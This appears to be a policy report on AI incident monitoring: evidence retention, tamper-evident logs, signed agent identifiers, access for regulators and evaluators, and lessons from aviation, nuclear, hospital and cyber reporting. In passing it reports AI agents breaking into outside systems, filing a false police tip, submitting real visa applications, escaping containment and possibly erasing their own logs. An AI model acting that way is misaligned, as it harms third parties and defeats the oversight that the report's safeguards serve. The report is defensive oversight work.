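Nobody can do such a search by hand. The president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, testified to Congress that developers now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). An outside monitor with the same logs would have the same problem, and would need to test its own search on incidents it already knew about.

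### What Cruise left out

The October 2023 crash of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco shows why monitors need more than a company's own summary. Cruise's staff knew by the next morning that the car had dragged a pedestrian. That day they met several agencies, including NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, the staff planned to play the video of the crash without explaining it. In some of the meetings, a poor internet connection disrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

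The DMV later wrote that it had not seen the footage of the dragging and had heard about it from another agency. It asked Cruise for the full video, received it on 13 October and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Without the tip from the other agency, the DMV might not have known to ask for the full video.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, and did not find that staff had set out to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The motive makes little difference to a monitor, because the same fact can be left out of a summary through carelessness or dishonesty.

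The video showed what the car did but not why. Engineers at the consultancy Exponent found from the car's data that its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. Incidents involving chatbots and agents seldom have an independent witness or video footage. If the developer's log is the only record, a regulator that receives only a summary has nothing to check it against.

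### What to report, keep and release

Full logs contain too much private material to include in every report. Ezell and colleagues therefore divide information about an agent into three groups and separate what belongs in a report from what a company should keep for investigators.

| | Put in the report | Keep, and release on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that contain nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and session codes |
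| System documentation and access | The exact model and system version, links to public documents, and harmless settings | Training methods, test results and a record of changes; for severe incidents, the surrounding code and access to the model |
| Tool information | Which tools the agent had, their versions, what they let it do and what logins they required | What the agent did with each tool, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

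A report on the false visa applications could include the model's name and the fact that it had a web browser. But an investigator would need the material in the last column to find out why the model moved from the practice form to the real one. That material includes the error shown when the practice form failed to load, the model's reasoning at that point and the addresses it tried next.

Users hold some of the evidence. A log of browser snapshots may not show that the user accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session, or gave the agent a saved password. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer such details, as many software companies do after a crash. An investigator should also ask for records of managers' decisions, which the three groups do not include.

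Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* lists common reasons a complete log can still be useless, including data that arrives too late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps. Timestamps matter particularly when an agent harms someone else's system, because the investigator has to match the developer's log to the victim's. If the two clocks differ by ten minutes, the investigator may have to find the agent's request among thousands of others that a busy server handled in that time.

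### Keeping the evidence

Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers "zero data retention", under which the company stored nothing unless the law required it.

Recent incidents took much longer than 30 days to find. Anthropic noticed the false homicide tip after 72 days, and the January break-in after more than six months. It could still investigate both because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests. If a customer's agent had done the same things and the logs had been kept for only 30 days, no logs would have remained to investigate.

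When the postponed rules of the EU's AI Act take effect, providers and deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Six months would have been slightly too short for the January break-in. For general-purpose models, companies that sign the code of practice agree to keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years. But a company can document an incident only after recognising it, and the code does not seem to require companies to keep ordinary conversations until then. A person with delusions may not see a doctor for months, and by then the chats could have been deleted.

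The voluntary US guidance of October 2026 also covers collecting and retaining evidence, but the details seem unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about the findings of a meeting with more than 400 participants, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for advanced AI.)

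Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep records for a default period, which they would extend if someone needs to investigate, with longer periods for risky uses such as financial decisions or purchases from a user's account. This seems sensible, since keeping everything for years would expose every user to a future leak. Developers also need to keep old models, because nobody can replay an incident on a model that no longer exists. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A faithful replay would also need the hidden instructions, filters and tools in use at the time of the incident.

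Investigators must also be able to trust that nobody has edited the log. Hoefer notes that the US guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs. FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026), part of the security rules for cloud services used by federal agencies, includes them among its indicators. The simplest protection is to send each entry immediately to a separate computer that lets entries be added but not changed or deleted, so an agent that takes over its own machine cannot erase the record of what it did.

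That does not stop the company itself from rewriting the log. To make rewriting visible, software can calculate a hash of each entry, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so changing entry 500 changes every hash after it. The company could recalculate them all, but they would no longer match a hash it had already sent to an outside monitor. If it sends the latest hash every evening, the monitor holds proof of what the log contained each day without having seen any of it.

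Arranging the hashes in a tree also helps protect privacy, because the company can prove that a conversation belongs to a log of a million by revealing about 20 hashes and none of the other conversations. A regulator could then examine one person's case and know that the record was the original.

These methods reveal changes to a log but not events it never recorded. They would not have helped with the batch of transcripts Anthropic overlooked in July 2026, because nobody had altered those files. A monitor therefore also needs a list of the systems that should produce logs, to check that no logs are missing.

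### Linking an action to its operator

Philadelphia's police could not trace the false tip themselves, but agent identifiers would make that possible. Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that each agent carry a code that identifies it as an AI, and as which one, to anyone it deals with.

A code alone would be easy to fake, so the operator has to sign it. The operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key, which its software uses to sign each request. The receiving website checks the signature with the public key and stores the code. If something goes wrong, the website's owner sends the code and the time to the operator, which can look up the session, the model version and the customer. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025. If Anthropic had signed the requests in its test and the police website had checked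 signatures, the department could have asked about the tip on the day it arrived.

A permanent code would let websites track one person's agent across the internet. The operator can avoid this by giving each session a new code that only the operator can link to a customer.

Escaped agents are harder to trace. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to send any network traffic a test agent needs through a monitored gateway, which could also sign that traffic. But if an agent found another way out, its traffic would not be signed. Identifiers like these signatures would therefore have worked better for the false tip, which went out through an open and intended connection, than for a break-in through an unknown gap.

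With open-weight models, the scheme can fail completely. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can remove the signing software, and the model's developer has neither the key nor the log. A website could turn away unsigned agents, but it would first have to tell them apart from people, whose browsers don't sign requests either. Companies that rent out computing power could help identify customers who run models on their machines. Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, so a register of a few large developers would miss many operators.

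### Who can get in

Some monitors have a legal right to see a developer's data, while others depend on an invitation. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | Who decides | What the monitor sees | Who may redact or delay publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | European Commission | Documents, and in an evaluation the model and its source code | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
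| Researcher access under the EU's Digital Services Act | A national regulator | Data from very large platforms and search engines | The researchers, who must protect personal and confidential data |
| Subpoenas and court disclosure | An agency or a judge | Documents and logs relevant to the case | The agency or judge, often at the company's request |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Anthropic may require narrow redactions but has no veto |
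| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with each assessor | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request a delay |

The Commission has the strongest formal powers, because the company does not choose the questions. If documents are not enough to judge whether a developer has complied, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and may ask for the source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. But the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation after an incident, as GovAI points out, so the Commission can leave its powers unused. The public may also never see the results of an evaluation.

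Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, researchers apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it lacks the data or if releasing them would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator decides. Researchers must publish their results free of charge. This makes the route unusually open, but it covers only services that the Commission has designated, which generally need at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. Even if the law covers that feature, it is unclear whether researchers could demand conversations that involved no search.

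Courts can reach much further into private records. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, a federal judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The requirement to preserve new logs ended that September. The court later required OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A family suing over a user's death could seek just that user's logs, which would intrude far less on privacy. But courts usually restrict who may read such material, and a settlement can keep it from the public permanently.

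Government agencies can also demand records without a lawsuit. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children from companion chatbots. The agency may publish its findings but not the companies' trade secrets. The White House's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) goes further for the government's own computers, requiring federal agencies to give their logs to CISA and the FBI on request after a compromise. Private AI developers do not seem to have an equivalent general duty.

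### Evaluators inside the companies

Legal powers are usually used after something has gone wrong, whereas an evaluator already inside a company can see an incident unfold. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The company's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

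This is a clear advance on earlier reviews. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, its non-public evidence consisted of internal documents the company shared, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer who relies on these sources may not know which other documents exist. A reviewer who can search a company's internal messages might find something like the footage Cruise did not mention, without having to ask for it.

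The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence, though. Examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot dismiss them. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them, so the company could presumably end the arrangement or decline to renew it. This gives the evaluators a reason to avoid antagonising Anthropic even if nobody pressures them.

Anthropic's publication terms seem to give the evaluator more freedom than OpenAI's, because OpenAI can redact anything confidential and request a delay. A delay is reasonable while engineers fix a weakness that attackers could use, but it should have a time limit. Redactions do less damage if the evaluator may state how many there are and whether they affect the conclusions. In its 2025 review, METR tried to mark the places where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions, so readers at least knew what they had to take on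 trust.

Johnson reports a different criticism, that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known non-profits and should use established security firms. Such firms have more experience reconstructing break-ins, but few have studied what leads a model to attack. An investigation of the Hugging Face breach needed both kinds of expertise. In July 2026 METR published a list of the questions that outside investigations of misbehaving agents should answer and the access they might need. A team from any organisation could use this list.

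Access is also of little use unless companies make specific claims that monitors can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. An evaluator could test a claim that monitors catch 95% of planted escapes within an hour, but could only give an impression of whether a company's agents are "well monitored". OpenAI has moved some way towards testable claims with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any training run of this kind on its most advanced models, and includes guidelines on investigating misalignment incidents.

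### Protecting users, secrets and systems

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, and may stop if they expect strangers to read their chats. Removing names only partly helps, because a user who describes their job, town and divorce may be easy to recognise. When a monitor needs to know how often something happens, a safer approach is for the monitor to write the search and the developer to run it and return only counts, as the FDA does with health records.

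Even a count can identify someone if it is small. Developers can add random noise to published totals, a method called differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about whether a particular person is in the data. Noise that typically shifts a total by about ten hardly matters if the total is 10,000, but it makes a total of five meaningless. Monitors are often looking for rare harms, so they may have to examine those cases confidentially instead of relying on published figures.

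Trade secrets justify less secrecy than companies sometimes claim. A competitor would gain little from knowing a model's version number, the number of incidents or the name of a tool. Training methods and the code around a model can be valuable, which justifies limiting investigators to viewing them in a secure room, but doesn't justify withholding them. Confidentiality agreements and penalties for leaks add some protection, but they can also silence an investigator who finds something the public ought to know, unless the agreement permits disclosure of serious dangers to a regulator.

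Every organisation that receives sensitive data is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but the harm could have been much greater if it had held copies of users' chats or an unreleased model. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's computers and taking away only notes and results.

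An investigator can replay an incident under the same arrangement, because sending inputs to a model doesn't require a copy of its weights. However, the developer could see which explanations the investigator was testing, and the investigator would have to trust that the model answering was the one involved in the incident. A hash of the weights, recorded before the incident, would prove that the developer had kept the right file, but not that the developer was running it during the replay. For the most serious incidents, the investigator would therefore also need to supervise the computers running the replay.

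## What reporting has changed in other safety fields

Collecting evidence about AI incidents is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to prevent harm. Other safety fields have collected incident reports for decades, but nobody can say with much confidence how many lives the reports have saved, because machines improved and rules became stricter over the same period. It is easier to check whether anyone corrected the hazard that a particular report described.

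### Nine industries compared

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each reporting system by seven design choices:

- whether the goal is to learn or to hold companies accountable
- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether the system covers safety, security or violations of rights
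- how far an event must have gone, from a mere hazard to actual harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards

The comparison shows which choices go together. For example, compulsory systems usually cover serious harm and send reports to a regulator. But Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting, so they could not compare them with industries that lack it. They also did not weigh costs against benefits, and they acknowledge that other policies might work better.

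The clearest figures Wei and Heim cite are about data breaches. A 2023 study by Aniket Kesari found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed a loophole exempting breaches of encrypted data even if the thief also took the key. Wei and Heim suggest that the duty to report may have deterred unsafe practices. If so, reporting requirements can reduce harm even if nobody learns from the reports, because companies want to avoid having anything to report.

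### Airlines that pool their data

In 1997 the FAA and the aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to identify the main causes of fatal crashes and agree on remedies. Airlines adopt the remedies voluntarily, but FAA inspectors check that airlines have considered the risks and can increase oversight of those that have not. A second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), combines voluntary reports with other safety data from operators that account for 99% of US airline flights.

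The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). The FAA credits CAST's work along with new aircraft, regulations and "other activities". Airbus, which sells aircraft, emphasises technology and safety culture in *A Statistical analysis of commercial aviation accidents* (2026). Flying was also becoming safer long before 1997. Werfelman's *Steady Improvement* (2024) reported that the risk to passengers has halved roughly every ten years for five decades.

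At that pace, the US risk would have fallen by 50% in the decade to 2008 anyway. The actual risk was about a third of the level expected from that trend, so CAST may have made a real difference. The comparison is rough because fatal crashes are so rare that the choice of first and last year greatly affects the result. ASIAS can explain very little of the fall, since it began only around 2008.

One of ASIAS's corrections is better evidence for it, because every step from report to correction can be traced. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that it sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to disregard it. ASIAS analysts worked out which conditions set off the false warnings, CAST developed two remedies, and reports of false warnings fell. The FAA does not say how far they fell or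 claim that this prevented a crash.

The same data did not prevent the midair collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025. Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chair, states in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that airline pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport in less than five years. An FAA program that automatically flagged risky encounters from position data generated 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and helicopters and airplanes could pass dangerously close without breaking one.

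The airport's controllers did see the pattern. After a near miss in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or eliminating the helicopter route where the collision later happened. When that failed, they asked the FAA to mark the dangerous spots on pilots' charts. The FAA refused because its charting rules reserved the term "hotspot" for hazards on the ground. Members of the group recalled getting no explanation of why managers had not moved the route.

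After the crash, the NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters in just over three years, including 85 in which the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically (Michigan Public, 2025). The FAA could have analysed the same data years earlier, but an outside body found the pattern within six weeks of the crash. The NTSB published its findings on 11 March 2025, and three days later the FAA removed that section of the route.

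### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The American nuclear industry began sharing incident reports systematically after a failure to share one contributed to its worst accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, then wrote a memo urging the company to send its other customers clearer instructions. The company still had not done so thirteen months later, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Operators there made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

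Later in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It analyses reports of equipment failures and mistakes, sends the lessons to every plant, and checks during inspections whether each plant has acted on them. The inspection teams include staff from other utilities and visit each plant about every two years. Operators set up a similar worldwide body in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster.

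*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains why nuclear utilities submit to oversight by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Each utility believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant in the country. INPO grades the plants and lets chief executives see how their rivals did, so a poor grade is embarrassing. It can also be expensive, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account.

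INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In March 1987, the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the plant's owner to change its senior management, and the two most senior executives left the following year. Rees concluded that peer pressure works partly because companies know the regulator can step in.

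Automatic emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators trained far more on simulators. Outsiders cannot easily separate these effects because INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold from the public the copies INPO had given it.

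### Hospitals with millions of reports

England and Wales launched a national reporting system for hospitals and other health services in 2003, and by 2019 it was receiving more than two million reports a year. It still seems to have missed most harm. In a study published in 2007, Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues reviewed the case notes of 1,006 admissions to one English hospital and found 110 in which an error or other safety incident had harmed the patient. The hospital's reporting system had picked up six of them. In 2012, the US health department's inspector general estimated that American hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14% of the harm to patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

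A hospital's reporting system can miss most incidents and still be useful if the hospital corrects the hazards that the reports do reveal. In 2015, Charitini Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed 43 studies to find out whether hospitals do this. They found some evidence that reports led to changes in how wards worked, but little evidence that patients fared better as a result.

Reports of misplaced feeding tubes led to repeated warnings but did not solve the problem. Nurses pass a tube through the patient's nose into the stomach, but it can end up in a lung, and liquid food pumped into a lung can kill. In 2005, after learning of 11 deaths, the National Patient Safety Agency, which ran the reporting system, told hospitals how to check the tube's position. It issued another alert in 2011, after reports of 21 more deaths. The health service issued a third in 2016, after 95 further cases in which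 food or medicine had entered the lungs or the space around them, 32 of them fatal. Reviewers found that the most common error was a doctor misreading the X-ray used to check the tube, often apparently without the training that the 2011 alert had required.

The alerts may still have prevented deaths. Hospitals used more than three million such tubes between 2011 and 2016, and no one knows how many patients would have died without the alerts. But the agency had correctly identified the hazard in 2005, so the health service did not need more reports.

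Critics of hospital reporting make much the same point. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae argued that healthcare had copied aviation's collection of reports but not its investigations, and had come to put too much weight on the number of reports. In a study published the same year, experts interviewed by Imogen Mitchell and colleagues complained that hospitals processed reports poorly, that doctors seldom took part and that staff saw little happen after reporting. They also blamed inadequate funding. The agency was abolished in 2012, and other bodies ran its system until England replaced it in 2024.

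### The rise and fall of a cyber review board

The Biden administration modelled the Cyber Safety Review Board on the NTSB. Its members, senior officials and industry executives, investigated major cyberattacks and published three reports between 2022 and 2024. The board had no power to demand documents or to make anyone follow its advice.

The third report was about Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people (Friedman, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board releases report on Microsoft Exchange intrusion*). They had obtained a digital key that let them forge access to the accounts. That September, Microsoft explained publicly how they had probably stolen it. The board kept asking for evidence, and in March 2024 Microsoft issued a correction saying it had found no proof of the theft it had described. Without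 an outside investigation, other companies might have spent money defending against the wrong attack.

It is harder to tell how far the board changed Microsoft's security, because outsiders don't know what the company would have done anyway. Microsoft had launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, five months before the board's report, and expanded it afterwards (Computer Weekly's *Microsoft beefs up cyber initiative after hard-hitting US report*). Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative actions aligned to CSRB* (2024) matches its plans to the board's recommendations. One plan was to keep all security logs for at least two years and make six months of them available to customers. The report probably made the programme larger and harder to abandon.

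On 20 January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked operation that had penetrated at least nine American telecoms companies (The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*). The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, citing misuse of resources and a need to focus on national security. In May, four Democratic senators asked the department to restore the board. The board never published a report on Salt Typhoon, so other companies could not learn from its investigation.

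The 2026 break-ins by AI agents revived interest in such a board. In *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, Johnson (2026) described a bill from Senator Ed Markey for a board of five members who would serve five-year terms and could subpoena witnesses. It would investigate near misses as well as attacks, and would not assign fault. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of both parties had also proposed a board. Neither bill appears to have passed.

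### What would carry over to AI

Independent analysis mattered in both the Washington and the Microsoft cases because the organisation that held the data had misread or misreported it. Johnson notes that AI developers largely control the investigation of their own incidents. Markey's board could use subpoenas to overcome this, but only for attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so it could not investigate a chatbot that fed its users' delusions.

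Pooling data would be easier for AI than for airlines in one respect, because a handful of developers hold most of the important records and an analyst would have few companies to persuade. But the developers are too few to stay anonymous, whereas 46 airlines were contributing to ASIAS in 2018. The nuclear example also depends on an accident at one company hurting the others. American utilities mostly had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they risked little by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one developer could gain users from another's accident. They might cooperate more readily if they expected a disaster at any company to bring strict regulation for all.

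People who report hazards need to hear what was done about them, and organisations that contribute to a hazard without knowing it need to be told. Helicopter operators around Washington were largely unaware that they were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures once it found out. OpenAI handled a breach in Australia much worse. In June 2026, its agents broke into a statistics portal used by the government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of this in August and emailed a general government inbox on 10 September, Johnson reports. A shared list of security contacts would be a simple remedy. Developers could also at least tell users who report a harmful answer whether they have changed anything.

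Someone must also have the power to require corrections. The NTSB can only recommend them, and it had long urged the FAA to require cockpit displays that use position broadcasts from nearby aircraft. In November 2024, the FAA replied to one such recommendation that it would not pursue additional requirements. The Washington collision happened two months later. Homendy reports that in a simulation, a system of this kind alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact, about 40 seconds earlier than the warning they received. An AI board that could only make recommendations would need the backing of a regulator, as INPO has. The EU has such a regulator for general-purpose models, but the United States has no general equivalent.

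INPO gets its money from the companies it inspects, which has kept it going for more than four decades. The cyber board depended on CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which has since lost around 1,000 workers (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). A compulsory levy on AI developers could give a board steady funding without letting them choose its staff. A law like Markey's would also make the board harder to abolish, though its members might still lose their posts early. In May 2025, President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair well before the vice chair's term ended.

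Speed is a harder problem, because the NTSB took a year to determine the cause of the Washington collision, and a developer may replace a chatbot several times in a year. A slow investigation would still be worthwhile for faults in how a company works, such as weak containment of test agents, because these can outlast any one model. Faults in a model need a faster process, probably run inside the developer, with outsiders checking the results. The uses of AI are also too varied to tackle all at once. CAST made progress by focusing on a few recurring kinds of crash, and an AI programme could start with equally specific failures, such as agents deleting data they were not asked to touch.

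Fixes should be easier to deliver and test in AI than in the other fields. A hospital alert works only if thousands of doctors and nurses change what they do, whereas a developer can correct a hosted chatbot for everyone within hours. The developer can also release the correction to a randomly chosen tenth of users first and compare how often the failure occurs with and without it. That would provide direct evidence of whether a report had made the chatbot safer, which aviation and medicine have rarely had. Developers can't do this with copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and they should correct the most dangerous faults for everyone at once.
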